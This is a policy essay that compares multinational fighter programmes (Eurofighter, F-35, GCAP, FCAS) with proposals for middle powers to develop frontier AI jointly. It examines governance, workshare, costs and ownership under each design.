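# Multinational fighter-jet programmes as lessons for joint AI development

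## The four fighter programmes and the proposals for joint AI

In a multinational fighter programme, several governments jointly fund the design of one combat aircraft and then buy it for their own air forces. European states have built aircraft this way since the Tornado of the 1970s, and the United States later brought allies into its F-35 programme. In the past few years, researchers and policy specialists have urged middle powers to develop artificial intelligence jointly as well. Middle powers are countries such as the UK, Japan, Canada, Korea, France and Germany, which have considerable technical and economic strength but cannot match the United States or China alone. Proponents argue that together these countries could build frontier AI, meaning the most capable general AI models at a given time.

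Allies have a long and mixed record of trying to share fighter jets, a strategic technology that few of them could afford alone. Of the four most relevant programmes, Eurofighter has supplied air forces for more than twenty years, the F-35 has passed a thousand deliveries, and GCAP is still in design. The FCAS aircraft was dropped in June 2026, before a prototype had flown.

### The programmes

The UK, Germany, Italy and Spain build the Eurofighter Typhoon together. France took part in the early talks but left in 1985 to build its own Rafale, and the other four set up a common company, Eurofighter GmbH, in 1986. The company is owned by BAE Systems of Britain, Leonardo of Italy, and Airbus, which holds the German and Spanish shares. The partners wanted an aircraft to win control of the air in a war with the Soviet Union, but it reached their squadrons from 2003, long after that threat had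 gone. It now attacks ground targets as well. Production continues in late 2026. Italy has ordered more Typhoons and expects to fly them into the 2060s, according to Marrone's *The New Partnership among Italy, Japan and the UK* (2025), a study from a Rome research institute. Britain expects to start retiring its own in the mid-2030s, according to the House of Commons Defence Committee's *The Global Combat Air Programme* (2025).

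The F-35 is an American aircraft with foreign partners. The US Department of Defense chose Lockheed Martin to develop it in 2001, so that three versions of one stealthy design could replace several older types. Eight allies helped pay for development: the UK, Italy, the Netherlands, Turkey, Canada, Australia, Denmark and Norway. The US removed Turkey from the programme in 2019. Other countries, including Japan and Germany, only buy the aircraft. It is in full production and sells well, even to governments that are paying for a rival. *The FCAS fighter jet looks like it’s dead* (2026), a commentary from the London think tank Chatham House, notes that Britain added a further version to its order in 2025 and that Germany was reportedly thinking of buying more.

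The Global Combat Air Programme (GCAP) began in December 2022, when Japan joined the UK and Italy in a project that the British had until then called Tempest. The new aircraft is meant to replace the British and Italian Typhoons and Japan's F-2. The three governments hold equal shares and act through a joint body set up by treaty. Edgewing, a joint company of BAE Systems, Leonardo and Japan Aircraft Industrial Enhancement, is responsible for the design. The partners aim to bring the aircraft into service in 2035. BAE Systems told the House of Commons Defence Committee that meeting this target would mean developing the core aircraft in half the time taken for the F-35 or the Typhoon.

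Funding delays held up GCAP in the first half of 2026, while its partners waited for a late British defence plan. In July they gave Edgewing an 18-month contract worth £4.6 billion (Kington, 2026, *Multibillion-dollar contract secures ‘major step forward’ for GCAP fighter jet*). Canada became an observer the same month, the first addition to the three founding countries (Young, Hepher and Plucinska, 2026, *New British prime minister gains early defense win with Canada fighter jet*). By October Edgewing had opened an engineering site in Turin, with British and Japanese sites due to follow within months (West, 2026, *Edgewing opens first GCAP engineering site in Turin*).

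The Future Combat Air System (FCAS) was a French, German and Spanish programme to meet the same need. President Emmanuel Macron and Chancellor Angela Merkel started it in 2017, and Spain joined two years later. It was meant to replace France's Rafale and the German and Spanish Eurofighters, according to AFP's *France, Germany abandon joint fighter jet project* (2026). Dassault Aviation, which makes the Rafale, represented France, and Airbus represented Germany and Spain. The plan combined a crewed fighter with drones and a secure data network called the combat cloud. *Germany and France drop joint fighter jet project* (Rinke, 2026) describes it as a €100 billion project. France and Germany gave up the fighter in June 2026 but intend to continue with the network.

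That leaves Germany looking for an aircraft. Its defence minister, Boris Pistorius, means to choose by the end of March 2027 between GCAP and a new European project, possibly with Saab of Sweden (Linnemann 2026, *Kampfjet-Nachfolge*). All of GCAP's founders would have to agree to admit Germany. The *Financial Times* reported in November that Italy's defence minister would offer Germany only observer status, with no role in the design. The Italian government strongly denied this and said it fully backed German membership (Kington 2026, *Italy backs rapid German membership path into GCAP fighter program*).

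On its own, "FCAS" normally means the Franco-German-Spanish project, but Britain has used the name too. The FCAS Technology Initiative, a British research scheme of 2015, paid for the early work that became Tempest and then GCAP. In March 2026 the defence minister Luke Pollard still referred to "FCAS/GCAP" in a written answer to Parliament, *Global Combat Air Programme* (2026).

### Why states share a fighter

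Countries develop fighters jointly mainly to share the cost of design and testing, which is roughly the same however many aircraft they build. If that cost is €20 billion, a round number chosen for illustration, an air force that buys 100 aircraft pays €200 million per aircraft on top of the price of building it. If four air forces buy 400 between them, the figure falls to €50 million. Partners never save the full difference, because working together adds its own costs, but few European states could order enough aircraft to do without the saving. Linnemann reports that Pistorius has ruled out a purely German fighter on the ground that German industry could not manage so large a project alone. Export sales spread the design cost over still more aircraft, which is why all three GCAP governments care about them.

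Governments also want to keep their engineers. A country may go thirty years between new fighters, and a design team without work breaks up. Marrone traces the British effort to the worry that the country's combat-aircraft industry would decline without a successor to the Typhoon or a continuing part in the F-35. Almost 600 organisations, from large companies to universities, work in GCAP's British supply chain. Some partners want to acquire skills they do not yet have. Trevor Taylor of the Royal United Services Institute, a defence think tank, told a hearing of the House of Commons Defence Committee that Italy and to some extent Germany had to catch up on the Tornado, and Spain on the Typhoon (*Future Aviation Capabilities*, 2024). He considers such cases the hardest in any joint project, because the country is paying and expects work that its firms cannot yet do.

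Another motive is independence from a stronger ally. An air force that buys an American fighter gets a proven aircraft but depends on American decisions about repairs and changes. Japan experienced this with the F-2, which it depended on the United States to develop. In 2018 Lockheed Martin offered Japan a cross between two of the company's existing fighters, but Japan declined because the company would disclose too little of the technology, according to Marrone. Italian officials and firms had a similar complaint about the F-35, parts of which reached them as "black boxes", sealed components that they could use but not open. The British government's 2018 strategy for combat aircraft defined sovereignty as having a choice in how to provide the capability "without relying on others". In a joint programme, however, each country relies on two or three others. The GCAP partners address this with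 a right they call freedom of modification, which lets each country change and upgrade its own aircraft without another state's consent.

The partners give these motives different weight. Japan, with China and North Korea nearby, presses above all for the 2035 date. Italy insists on equal access to the technology. Germany would find it hard to accept a programme that gave its industry no development work. France needs an aircraft that can carry nuclear weapons and land on a carrier, neither of which Germany asked for. Chatham House argues that Europe could tolerate such differences when American protection looked secure. In the 1980s and 1990s, European governments treated fighters partly as industrial and export policy, and ended up with three competing designs: the Typhoon, the Rafale and Sweden's Gripen.

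### Dividing the work

Five terms recur in every dispute about these programmes, and one hypothetical example will illustrate them all. Countries A, B and C agree to develop a fighter and order 50, 30 and 20 aircraft respectively.

A country's workshare is the portion of design and production work that goes to its industry. Under the rule of *juste retour*, French for "fair return", each country's workshare matches its share of the funding. If country A pays half the cost, B 30 per cent and C 20 per cent, their firms receive work in the same proportions. If the best radar maker is in B but B has already filled its quota, the radar job goes to a less experienced firm in C, or the two firms split it. Under best-value contracting, the radar makers compete on price and quality and B's firm wins, but C may end up paying for a fifth of the programme and winning a twentieth of the work. Lucia Retter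 of the research organisation RAND Europe told the House of Commons Defence Committee that partners should settle the balance between *juste retour* and this "best athlete" approach at the very start. Eurofighter followed *juste retour*, with workshare tied to the number of aircraft each country first promised to buy, while the F-35 relied on competition.

The prime contractor is the company that answers to the customer for the whole aircraft and directs the other suppliers. If the radar arrives late or does not fit in the nose, the three governments complain to the prime contractor, which deals with the radar maker. Lockheed Martin has this role on the F-35.

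Ten years later, country C wants a more powerful radar. The new one is heavier, runs hotter and needs different software, any of which could cause problems elsewhere in the aircraft. The design authority, the body responsible for the design, must approve such changes throughout the aircraft's life. A country can have a large workshare but no design authority, so C's factories might build a fifth of every aircraft and C would still need someone else's permission to modify its own.

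### What a joint AI project would build

The AI models behind today's chatbots are very large files of numbers, called weights. To produce the weights, a developer needs a vast collection of text and other data, tens of thousands of specialised chips running together, and researchers who know how to use both. In the first stage of training, the computers predict what comes next in a passage from the data, compare the prediction with the real continuation, and adjust the weights slightly to improve the next prediction. They repeat this trillions of times over weeks or months. Further training then makes the model useful. People or other models grade its answers, or it attempts problems whose solutions a computer can check, and the computers adjust the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely.

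Anyone with a finished model's weights and enough computers can run and alter the model, and copying the weights costs almost nothing. A fighter serves for decades, but a frontier model falls behind within months, and its developer is usually working on the successor before the model's public release. A partnership that wanted to stay at the frontier would therefore have to keep paying for new models indefinitely.

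*A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) urges middle powers to pool computing power, researchers, specialised data and the first, most expensive stage of training. It estimates that the United States has about 75 per cent of the world's AI computing power, China 15 per cent and the European Union 5 per cent. Researchers seem less scarce, since 87 of the 100 most-cited in AI come from or work in countries other than the United States and China. That figure somewhat overstates the middle powers' strength, because it includes any French or Canadian scientist who has spent a whole career in California, and the proposal depends on some of these expatriates returning.

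### Why compare AI with fighters

Advocates of joint AI seldom mention fighters. For precedents, Abecassis and colleagues offer Airbus, the airliner maker that grew out of a Franco-German partnership, and CERN, the European particle-physics laboratory near Geneva. Both succeeded, but their tasks were easier in some respects. CERN publishes its results, and no member is worse off when another reads them. Airbus sells to airlines around the world, which don't expect to have to rewrite their aircraft's software during a war.

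Abecassis and colleagues propose a joint effort because of dangers closer to those that worry an air force. They fear that a foreign supplier could restrict its service or withhold its best capabilities, and that a state with better AI could gain a military lead. Partners in fighter programmes have had to share secrets under that kind of pressure, and to rely on companies that compete with one another for exports. Chatham House concludes from FCAS that governments have few means of making such companies cooperate. A modern fighter also needs constant software updates, so whoever supplies them keeps some control over aircraft that other countries have already paid for.

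The record supports at least three competing readings. One is that middle powers should build together as equals, as the GCAP partners are trying to do. Another is that they should join a leader's programme, as the F-35 partners did, and accept a smaller say in exchange for a product that works. The third, which treats FCAS as a warning, is that a single country or company should keep the lead while the others contribute in ways that don't involve joint construction. These readings differ on how to divide the work, what joint development costs, who controls the software, what happens when a partner leaves, and whether AI is enough like a fighter jet for the lessons to apply.

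## The case for building together as equals

Countries that develop a fighter as equals want each partner to control its own aircraft. The British, Italian and Japanese governments listed "national sovereignty and freedom of action" among the aims of GCAP's founding treaty. An equal partner pays only part of the cost, employs engineers who know how the aircraft works, and helps decide what it should do. Britain's minister for defence procurement applied the argument to wartime, telling the House of Commons Defence Committee that Britain would still be able to service and support its aircraft in "a situation of heightened military strife".

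Eurofighter's partners were equals too, and their aircraft came late. The House of Commons Defence Committee attributed part of the delay and cost to "structural failings", and found on a visit to Italy that the Italians had reached the same conclusion. If the structure was at fault, new partners could remain equals and change the structure. The British government took this view in its March 2025 reply to the committee, agreeing that the Global Combat Air Programme (GCAP) needed "an empowered joint delivery organisation".

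The GCAP partners also suit one another. All three air forces need to start replacing their current fighters around 2035. Each country already has a company that can lead the work at home (BAE Systems in Britain, Leonardo in Italy and Mitsubishi Heavy Industries in Japan). Richard Berthon, the defence ministry's director for future combat air, told the committee that Italy and Japan both had "a credible sovereign industrial base and technology". The three countries had never built a combat aircraft together, and almost all of Japan's earlier defence partnerships were with the United States. Still, the GCAP partners started with fewer conflicting requirements than France and Germany had in FCAS.

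### One customer and one designer

Ministers from the three countries signed the treaty in Tokyo on 14 December 2023. Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs has published the full text as the *Convention on the Establishment of the Global Combat Air Programme*. All three parliaments had approved it by November 2024, according to the UK government. The treaty created an international organisation, GIGO, which consists of a Steering Committee and, below it, the GCAP Agency. Each government has the same number of representatives on the committee, and the delegations take turns chairing it. The agency runs the programme from the first designs to the disposal of the last aircraft.

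The organisation is a legal person, so it can own property, go to court and sign contracts. The Agency can therefore sign one contract with a company on behalf of all three governments. Britain's defence ministry told the MPs that this avoids two older methods, in which either a "lead nation" signs contracts for everybody or the governments try to coordinate three national contracts with a single company.

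The partners were careful about who would hold the senior posts. The Steering Committee elects the Agency's chief executive, and the chief executive and directors must come from different countries. Most of the staff are officials from the three governments, which have promised not to try to influence them. Britain got the headquarters, Japan's Masami Oka became the Agency's first chief executive, and Italy chose Marco Zoff as the first head of the industrial side.

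Zoff runs Edgewing, which its three parent companies agreed to form in December 2024. As design authority, Edgewing oversees engineering, airworthiness and certification for the life of the aircraft. The British government says the three companies preferred joint teams that develop intellectual property together because such teams can draw on the best each country has. Edgewing shares a headquarters in Reading, west of London, with the Agency, so the customer and the designer can settle many things in person.

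Suppose the Japanese air force asks for more range. The Steering Committee should first agree on a joint requirement. The Agency then turns it into technical specifications, divides these into work packages and signs a contract with Edgewing. Edgewing's engineers work out where to put the extra fuel, and the company approves the changes to the airframe. If the fuel makes the aircraft too heavy to meet another requirement, the Agency looks for a solution and proposes it to the Steering Committee. If the Agency and Edgewing disagree over the contract, a conciliation committee tries to settle the dispute. Most contracts should also provide for arbitration.

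The treaty also lets the Agency place contracts for something that only one or two of the countries want. If Britain and Italy had no use for the longer range, Japan could in principle pay for an optional fuel tank without persuading them to adopt it.

Now suppose each defence ministry had its own contract with its own national company. Adding fuel capacity would mean changing all three contracts, and each ministry would want a price from its company and approval from its lawyers and finance officials. If the ministries took two, four and nine weeks, the change would take nine weeks. If the slowest then asked for an amendment, the other two would have to review the proposal again. A fighter's design goes through many such changes. With a joint Agency, most of them need only one approval, from people who work solely on the programme.

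The governments remain at the top, however, and the treaty leaves much of their power undefined. Amending the treaty or admitting a new member requires unanimity. For ordinary business, the text published by Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs refers to a separate arrangement on how the Steering Committee decides. If the three delegations must agree on everything, any one of them can block a decision. The governments may also list contracts that the Agency cannot sign without the committee's approval. If they disagree about the treaty itself, they must consult one another, and no court or arbitrator can rule on the dispute. The new structure can keep routine disputes from reaching the governments, but it cannot resolve a dispute if the governments refuse to compromise.

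The British government has promised decisions "made quickly and at the appropriate level", and ways to involve home governments "when required". How quickly decisions are made will depend largely on how often those governments decide they need to be involved.

### Contracts and money in 2026

The Agency placed its first joint contract on 1 April 2026, more than two years after the treaty was signed. UK Defence Journal (2026) reported that it was worth £686 million and ran only until 30 June. Before this contract, the ministries had paid for the work through three national contracts, an arrangement the Agency was supposed to replace. Oka welcomed the change to "a fully-fledged international programme".

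The contract was so short because Britain had not found its share of the money for a longer one. The British defence investment plan, due in 2025, was late because generals and politicians were fighting over the budget. Kington (2026) reports in *UK defense plan to unlock fresh GCAP contract before Farnborough Airshow* that the £686 million kept engineers at work for three months while the dispute continued. Francis Tusa, the editor of a British defence newsletter, told Kington that the Italians were irritated and the Japanese more so. Tusa had heard that Japan's prime minister threatened to cancel a visit to Britain before the G7 summit in June and meet the French instead. The visit went ahead, and the British prime minister, Keir Starmer, signed a commitment during it to find the funds.

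The plan finally appeared on 30 June, the day the contract ran out. It gave GCAP £8.6 billion over four years, while the industry had expected about £6 billion. Three days later the Agency awarded Edgewing the £4.6 billion contract, which pays for the rest of the concept phase and further detailed design. Spending rises only a little, from about £229 million a month to £256 million, but the companies can now plan for 18 months instead of three. Kington expected Edgewing to then award contracts to three-country groups of companies working on the electronics and the engines.

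The Turin site opened in October. Its first engineers are on loan from the three parent companies, and some have moved there from Japan with their families. West reports that the planned British and Japanese sites will have the same role as Turin, so no country will have the only engineering centre.

Supporters can take some comfort from this. Japan and Italy pressed Britain, which paid more than expected, and the work never stopped. The partners could keep working through the joint institutions while one of them sorted out its finances.

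Yet the Agency had no means of solving the problem itself. A budget dispute in London nearly halted work in three countries, and the remedy came from a meeting of prime ministers rather than from routine joint management. MPs had seen the danger in January 2025, when they urged the government to consider a multi-year funding arrangement to reassure the partners. The government replied that it was committed to the programme but did not promise such an arrangement. The 2026 plan does cover four years, but Tusa pointed out that the ministry had asked for £28 billion in all and received £15 billion, of which £4.7 billion still had to be found. The ministry also has to make £10.7 billion in savings. The current contract ends around the turn of 2028, and Edgewing will then need another.

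### The same argument for AI

The financial reason for sharing a fighter also applies to AI models. Abecassis and colleagues distinguish the cost of running a model, which grows with the number of users, from the cost of training it, which doesn't. Ten countries that each train their own model pay the larger cost, training, ten times. Abecassis and colleagues estimate that the most expensive training run will cost $6.6 billion in 2028, up from $0.5 billion in 2025, and the largest computer cluster $20.6 billion, up from $3 billion. They assume that costs will keep growing at past rates, 2.4 times a year for training runs and 1.9 times for clusters, and advise treating the figures with caution. The figures also cover only one run and one cluster, while a company at the frontier carries out many experiments and several large runs.

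Middle powers already spend public money on AI, but separately. Sweden, Singapore and Spain have each paid for language models. According to *Airbus for AI* (Tan, Jackson and colleagues, 2025), hardly anybody uses the resulting models. Private companies have struggled as well. In mid-2025 ChatGPT had about 80 per cent of the world market for consumer chatbots, while the chatbot of Mistral, the leading French AI company, had less than 4 per cent even in France. The paper describes a coordination problem in which national laboratories compete for money and prestige, so none has much reason to merge with a rival, even though they could achieve more together. Governments supply much of the money and could insist on cooperation.

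The political argument grew stronger in June 2026, when the US government used export controls to shut down Anthropic's Fable 5, then the leading AI model, for domestic cybersecurity reasons. Leicht (2026) writes in *The Moonshot* that the government did not even seriously consider the effects on allies. Leicht argues that if the best AI gives its owners a decisive economic and military advantage, and allies can't rely on American permission to use it, a country would need its own frontier model at almost any price. Since no middle power could afford one alone, several would have to build it together.

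The argument holds if its premises are true, but Leicht normally argues against them. Models slightly behind the frontier may be good enough, the United States may prove more dependable than it looked that week, or a different technical approach may let others catch up. But Leicht also thinks the evidence has been moving towards the worst case. GCAP's advocates reason in much the same way, but nobody doubts that an air force needs fighters, whereas the value of owning a frontier model rather than renting one is still a forecast.

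### Three designs for a joint AI effort

Abecassis and colleagues propose a partnership with a "semi-distributed structure". It would have a few core sites, fewer than it has member countries, because they believe good researchers need to be together in large numbers. Computers elsewhere could do part of the work. Members would contribute money, computing power, data or staff. Abecassis and colleagues mention CERN, where contributions are proportional, as a possible model for how much each member should give and receive. Appointed leaders would run the partnership day to day, overseen by the member states but with enough freedom to avoid the slow search for consensus that has held back some earlier projects.

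Members would get access to the resulting models, probably under licence, and companies in each country could build their own products on them. Members might all have the same rights, or their rights might depend on what they had contributed. Licensing is only an example, and the founders could instead run the models centrally or publish them for anyone to use. Whatever they choose, they would need rules for trade secrets, because AI companies keep their most important methods secret and seldom patent them.

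The proposal by Tan and colleagues is more commercial. Each country would nominate a "national entity", which might be a private company such as Mistral or Canada's Cohere, or a public institution such as Japan's RIKEN. These would form a joint Public AI Company to train models, share computers and sell a common product. The national entities would adapt the models to local languages and laws and run them in their own data centres. Tan and colleagues compare these entities to national airlines, which fly aircraft made by a common manufacturer. A Spanish or Japanese AI company would own the versions it adapted.

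The proposal is modelled on Airbus, where France took the avionics and final assembly, Germany the fuselage, Britain the wings and Spain the tail. But it would have no permanent national quotas, and managers could make decisions for commercial reasons. It would begin with "four labs, not twenty", though elsewhere the paper says two would be enough. Ten people with about $150,000 worth of computing time could build a first product in three months using models that others have already released. A $2 billion frontier model would come later, if at all, and the company should have milestones and a plan for closing down if it misses them.

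That is a modest beginning, and it is unclear how the company would get from there to the frontier. Four laboratories risk little by cooperating on a cheap prototype, but once the project costs billions, their governments will care a great deal about where the data centres go. Tan and colleagues expect this political interest, and they leave the legal form open, from a full merger to a loose federation. That form would determine how well the company could resist political pressure.

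Leicht's design starts instead with a laboratory large enough to match the leading American ones. The founding coalition would be the European Union, Canada and Australia. Britain, Japan and South Korea would have a standing invitation, but Leicht doubts they would reliably join, since they depend on the United States for their security. If that is right, the AI coalition would start without Britain and Japan, two of GCAP's three founders.

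A small group of distinguished researchers would run the laboratory like a private AI company. It would buy companies such as Mistral and Cohere for their people and technology and pay little attention to their existing structures. Most of the engineers should come from American laboratories because of the knowledge they would bring, which Leicht calls "somewhat legal industrial espionage". Each government would appoint a "project czar", a senior politician or official with an expert staff, to deal with the laboratory. The czars would stay out of the technical work, but they would warn the laboratory when it was about to cross a political line and tell their governments when government actions were getting in the laboratory's way.

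### The price of reaching the frontier

Leicht puts the cost at about $500 billion over four years and gives a figure for each part.

| Item | Cost |
| --- | --- |
| Chips and data centres | $275–300 billion |
| Rented and repurposed computers until these are ready | $25 billion |
| Electricity and grid improvements | $13 billion |
| Buying existing AI companies | $25 billion |
| Staff | $65 billion |
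| Use of foreign AI agents in the first 18 months | $3 billion |
| Payments to keep political support | $80 billion |
| Total | $486–511 billion |

Computing and power take up about two thirds of the total. That money would buy about 3 million advanced chips, which need 5 to 6 gigawatts of electricity, the output of several large power stations. Nearly all the chips would have to come from American companies, and the US government could forbid the sale. Leicht proposes threatening to withhold things the American industry needs, such as the Dutch machines that print the most advanced chips. This might work, but the coalition would use up its strongest leverage on the project.

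The $80 billion for political support is larger than the wage bill. It would fund cheaper electricity for industry, payments to towns with data centres, and compensation for people whom AI harms. Leicht calls it "a package of bribes". Governments would have to spend for about two years before they had a frontier model, while AI might be growing less popular with their voters.

Some of the figures are loose. Leicht budgets $10 billion for 150 senior researchers on $5–8 million a year, but those salaries come to between $3 billion and $4.8 billion over four years. The difference hardly affects the total, and Leicht says the estimates are only meant to be of the right order of magnitude. The price of chips and data centres affects the total far more, and Leicht admits to not being an expert on it.

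Abecassis and colleagues have a much smaller project in mind. They put the cost at several billion dollars for each model by 2028 and tens of billions for the infrastructure. They count on five large European data centres planned for 2027, each with at least 100,000 specialised chips. Together, these would have about a sixth of Leicht's 3 million chips, if the chips are comparable. They argue that clever methods can replace some of the spending, and cite Mistral and the Chinese company DeepSeek, which came fairly close to the leaders for much less money. Leicht considers the low Chinese figures "wildly misleading" because they cover only the final training run. A laboratory also needs computers for failed experiments, later stages of training, and the AI agents that now do much of its programming. Leicht's argument is stronger here, and Abecassis and colleagues concede that keeping up with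 the frontier would probably take significantly more investment.

Leicht expects some readers to take the essay as a plan and send it to their superiors. Others will read it as a demonstration that the idea is absurd, and will decide that frontier AI is beyond the middle powers. Leicht says that the project is the only thing worth doing if the worst case comes true, but also that "in the real world, none of this will happen", and for now prefers deals for access to American models. The essay describes what a serious attempt would require, but since Leicht does not expect anyone to make one, it helps the case for equal partnership less than its detail might suggest.

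The proposals also disagree about whether a partnership would be worthwhile if it failed to reach the frontier. Abecassis and colleagues say the investment "is not all-or-nothing", because the partnership would still have brought researchers home, collected good data and built useful computers. Leicht replies that if the United States withholds its best models, a second-best one will not protect anybody, and if it doesn't, countries can save money by buying the best ones.

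A government might also face something between those two cases, such as losing access for a few weeks or only for military uses. A model some months behind the frontier would then be a valuable reserve. Leicht grants that such models are useful, including for some extra bargaining power with American suppliers, and would encourage companies to build them. But a reserve model is worth far less than $500 billion, so the partners would have to agree beforehand whether they were paying for a reserve or a frontier model.

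### Who decides, who pays and who owns the result

| | Who decides | Who pays | Who owns the result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GCAP | The three governments set requirements, the Agency signs contracts, and Edgewing approves the design | The three governments | Each country owns its aircraft, and the companies develop the technology jointly |
| Abecassis and colleagues | Appointed leaders, under the oversight of member states | Members, in money, computers, data or staff | The founders choose, with licences for members as the working assumption |
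| Tan and colleagues | Company managers for the shared product, national entities for local versions | Governments, through investment, computers and advance orders, and later customers | National entities own the versions they adapt |
| Leicht | The founders run the laboratory, and coalition members have votes | Mostly national treasuries | The public at first, with private shareholders later |

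All three proposals share GCAP's central idea of keeping governments out of daily technical decisions. Tan and colleagues come closest to Edgewing, since they too would form a joint company from national ones that continue to exist. Their locally owned versions also resemble GCAP's freedom of modification. Leicht would go further than Edgewing and absorb the national companies, so that no engineer had a parent company to return to. That should reduce divided loyalties, but a government that had spent years building up a national champion would be much harder to persuade.

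In other ways the AI proposals are less equal than GCAP. The fighter's three founders have the same number of seats and will each have an engineering site. Under the proportional arrangement that Abecassis and colleagues borrow from CERN, a country that paid more could receive more access, and with fewer core sites than members, some countries would have none. Leicht would let outside countries buy access without a vote. These are sensible concessions to efficiency, but each creates junior partners, who are the most likely to ask whether they would do better dealing with Washington directly.

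None of the three designs has a real equivalent of the GCAP Agency, a customer whose own staff can write a specification and refuse to pay for work that doesn't meet it. Leicht's czars each work for one government, and the leaders whom Abecassis and colleagues describe would run the project themselves while states watched. An AI partnership might find such a body harder to set up, because air forces can say roughly what range and payload they need in 2035, but nobody can write a useful specification for a frontier model that far ahead. Without one, though, the governments would have only the laboratory's own account of its progress.

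Leicht asks for a firmer financial commitment than the GCAP partners have given. Members would hand over most of their resources at the start and could not withdraw them early, whereas GCAP works with annual budgets, contracts of limited length and a right to leave on a year's notice. The difference would matter more for AI than for aircraft. GCAP got through three months of uncertainty with its 2035 date officially unchanged. Leicht hopes to have a frontier model within two years of launch, so a three-month delay would use up an eighth of that time while the American companies continued to advance.

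## The case for joining a leader's programme

A middle power can pay a small part of the cost of a fighter that its strongest ally is developing anyway, instead of building one with equals. Supporters expect this to deliver more capability, and sooner, than a joint project among weaker countries. The leader needs the aircraft for its own forces, so the programme survives if a junior partner runs short of money. One government and one prime contractor make the main decisions, and the leader's orders alone can keep a factory running for decades.

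Many governments also want a closer tie to the leader. Winslow Wheeler, a former defence specialist in the US Congress, said in Fortune (2025) that F-35 customers are "buying a relationship with the United States", and that people used to crave that relationship. By then Portugal's outgoing defence minister was citing American policy as a reason to reconsider buying the aircraft.

### What the F-35 partners paid for

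Eight allies joined the development of the F-35, then called the Joint Strike Fighter, at one of three levels depending on how much they paid. *Joint Strike Fighter Acquisition* (2003), a report by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, sets out the terms. At the time, the Pentagon expected development to cost about $33 billion.

| Country | Level | Cash contribution | Share of development cost | Aircraft planned in 2003 | Staff in the programme office |
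| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| UK | I | $2,056 million | 6.2% | 150 | 10 |
| Italy | II | $1,028 million | 3.1% | 131 | 5 |
| Netherlands | II | $800 million | 2.4% | 85 | 3 |
| Turkey | III | $175 million | 0.5% | 100 | 1 |
| Australia | III | $144 million | 0.4% | 100 | 1 |
| Norway | III | $122 million | 0.4% | 48 | 1 |
| Denmark | III | $110 million | 0.3% | 48 | 1 |
| Canada | III | $100 million | 0.3% | 60 | 1 |

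Together the partners paid 13.7 per cent of the cost and planned to buy 22.8 per cent of the aircraft. In proportion to their planned orders, they would have paid about $7.5 billion rather than $4.5 billion. The smallest contributors did best on this measure. Turkey paid 0.5 per cent of the cost and planned to buy 3.2 per cent of the aircraft, whereas Britain paid 6.2 per cent and planned to buy only 4.7 per cent. The partners also had some protection against overruns, because the United States could not raise a partner's contribution without that partner's consent, though they would still pay more if the price of each aircraft went up.

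Britain's extra money bought influence. One of its ten officials in the programme office was deputy head of the systems engineering team. Britain took part in the final choice of contractor, helped decide which features to give up to save money, and got its own military needs into the official requirements. A Level III partner had one official in the office and no direct vote on requirements. Every partner had a seat on the executive committee, and their staff could read most of the unclassified documents. But Britain could use the technical data for future work on any version of the F-35, while Level III partners could use it only for the joint project.

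The formal differences are smaller now that the F-35 is in production. According to the Dutch Ministry of Defence's annual progress report, *Jaarlijkse voortgangsrapportage 2024*, each partner has one representative on the programme's highest board, which meets about twice a year and decides by consensus. The F-35 Joint Program Office, which runs the programme day to day, acts for the US government.

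### Competing for the work

The Pentagon awarded F-35 contracts on best value, without guaranteeing partner countries a share of the work, because it expected competition to keep costs down. European production of the earlier F-16 had followed the traditional approach of guaranteeing such shares, and GAO had found that this made the aircraft more expensive to manufacture. Governments that wanted to take part in F-35 production had to exempt the programme from national rules requiring foreign arms suppliers to place work locally, a condition the Danish Business Authority describes as "an unalterable demand".

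The programme never relied purely on competition. Before countries joined, Lockheed Martin sent engineers to assess their companies. It then signed agreements with some governments and suppliers about which contracts they could bid for and how much these might be worth. In at least one case it promised a company work that would cover a major part of the return its country expected. Pentagon officials conceded to GAO that such agreements departed from the competitive approach, and hoped they would not become widespread.

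Partners began to complain within a few years. Italy was in "tough negotiations" with Lockheed Martin over workshare, Norway was rethinking its participation, and even Britain worried about how little technology it was receiving, according to FlightGlobal's *Meanwhile, Lockheed Martin and USA face disclosure issue*. One partner told GAO that some of its companies had missed the chance to bid because American export licences took too long. Norwegians told Wastnage, a reporter for the same magazine, that they had accepted competition when they joined but that obstacles had kept their industry from winning work. They doubted their parliament would approve the purchase unless Norwegian firms got a fair share of it.

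The programme office, the Pentagon and Lockheed Martin replied that the unsuccessful companies had bid far too high, and advised them on how to do better next time. Lockheed Martin also said that most of the remaining work for partners would come later, especially for those with less developed aerospace industries. These countries were more likely to get "build-to-print" work, in which a factory makes parts to somebody else's drawings. The programme office made Lockheed Martin's fee depend partly on partner companies' opportunities to compete, but GAO noted that it had not checked whether real competition followed.

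Junior partners also won promises of work by protesting. After an ultimatum from Norway, Lockheed Martin and its main subcontractor, Northrop Grumman, promised contracts worth $50–300 million each to companies in Australia, Denmark and Turkey, and began negotiating a similar one with Kongsberg of Norway (FlightGlobal, *Complaints from Norway and others about lack of participation*). Norway was still considering withdrawal in early 2006 but decided in May to stay (Lunde, *Norway's Future Fighter Competition*). By February 2007 all eight partners had signed up for production (Lockheed Martin, 2007). The junior partners had leverage because they had not yet committed to buying the aircraft.

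Norway benefited from its patience. In April 2025 it became the first country to receive all its planned F-35s, and the 52 aircraft arrived on schedule, according to the Norwegian Ministry of Defence's *Norway unveils its first new super missile, JSM* (2025). Kongsberg has since signed a further agreement, worth an expected 2 billion kroner, to make rudders and other parts until 2030.

### The Dutch return

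The Netherlands paid $800 million towards development of the F-35. By the end of 2023 its companies had won production orders worth about $3.17 billion, nearly four times as much, including $402 million in that year. The Dutch Ministry of Defence expects the total to exceed $9 billion by about 2045. The country also hosts a regional warehouse for spare parts and a centre for engine maintenance. It had received 40 aircraft by the end of 2024 and plans to have 57 by 2028. The F-35 finished replacing the Dutch F-16 in September 2024.

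This is a good result, but the $3.17 billion is revenue, not profit. Companies must pay for wages and materials out of it, and it went to private firms, while taxpayers provided the $800 million. The two sums also come from different decades, so inflation makes the return look larger than it was. The comparison also leaves out the work the Dutch would have won if they had simply bought the finished aircraft. The Dutch Ministry of Defence's *Programma doorontwikkeling F-35* (2026), a letter to parliament from two ministers, credits early participation with putting Dutch industry in a strong position. The ministers' formal evaluation of the purchase is due at the end of 2026.

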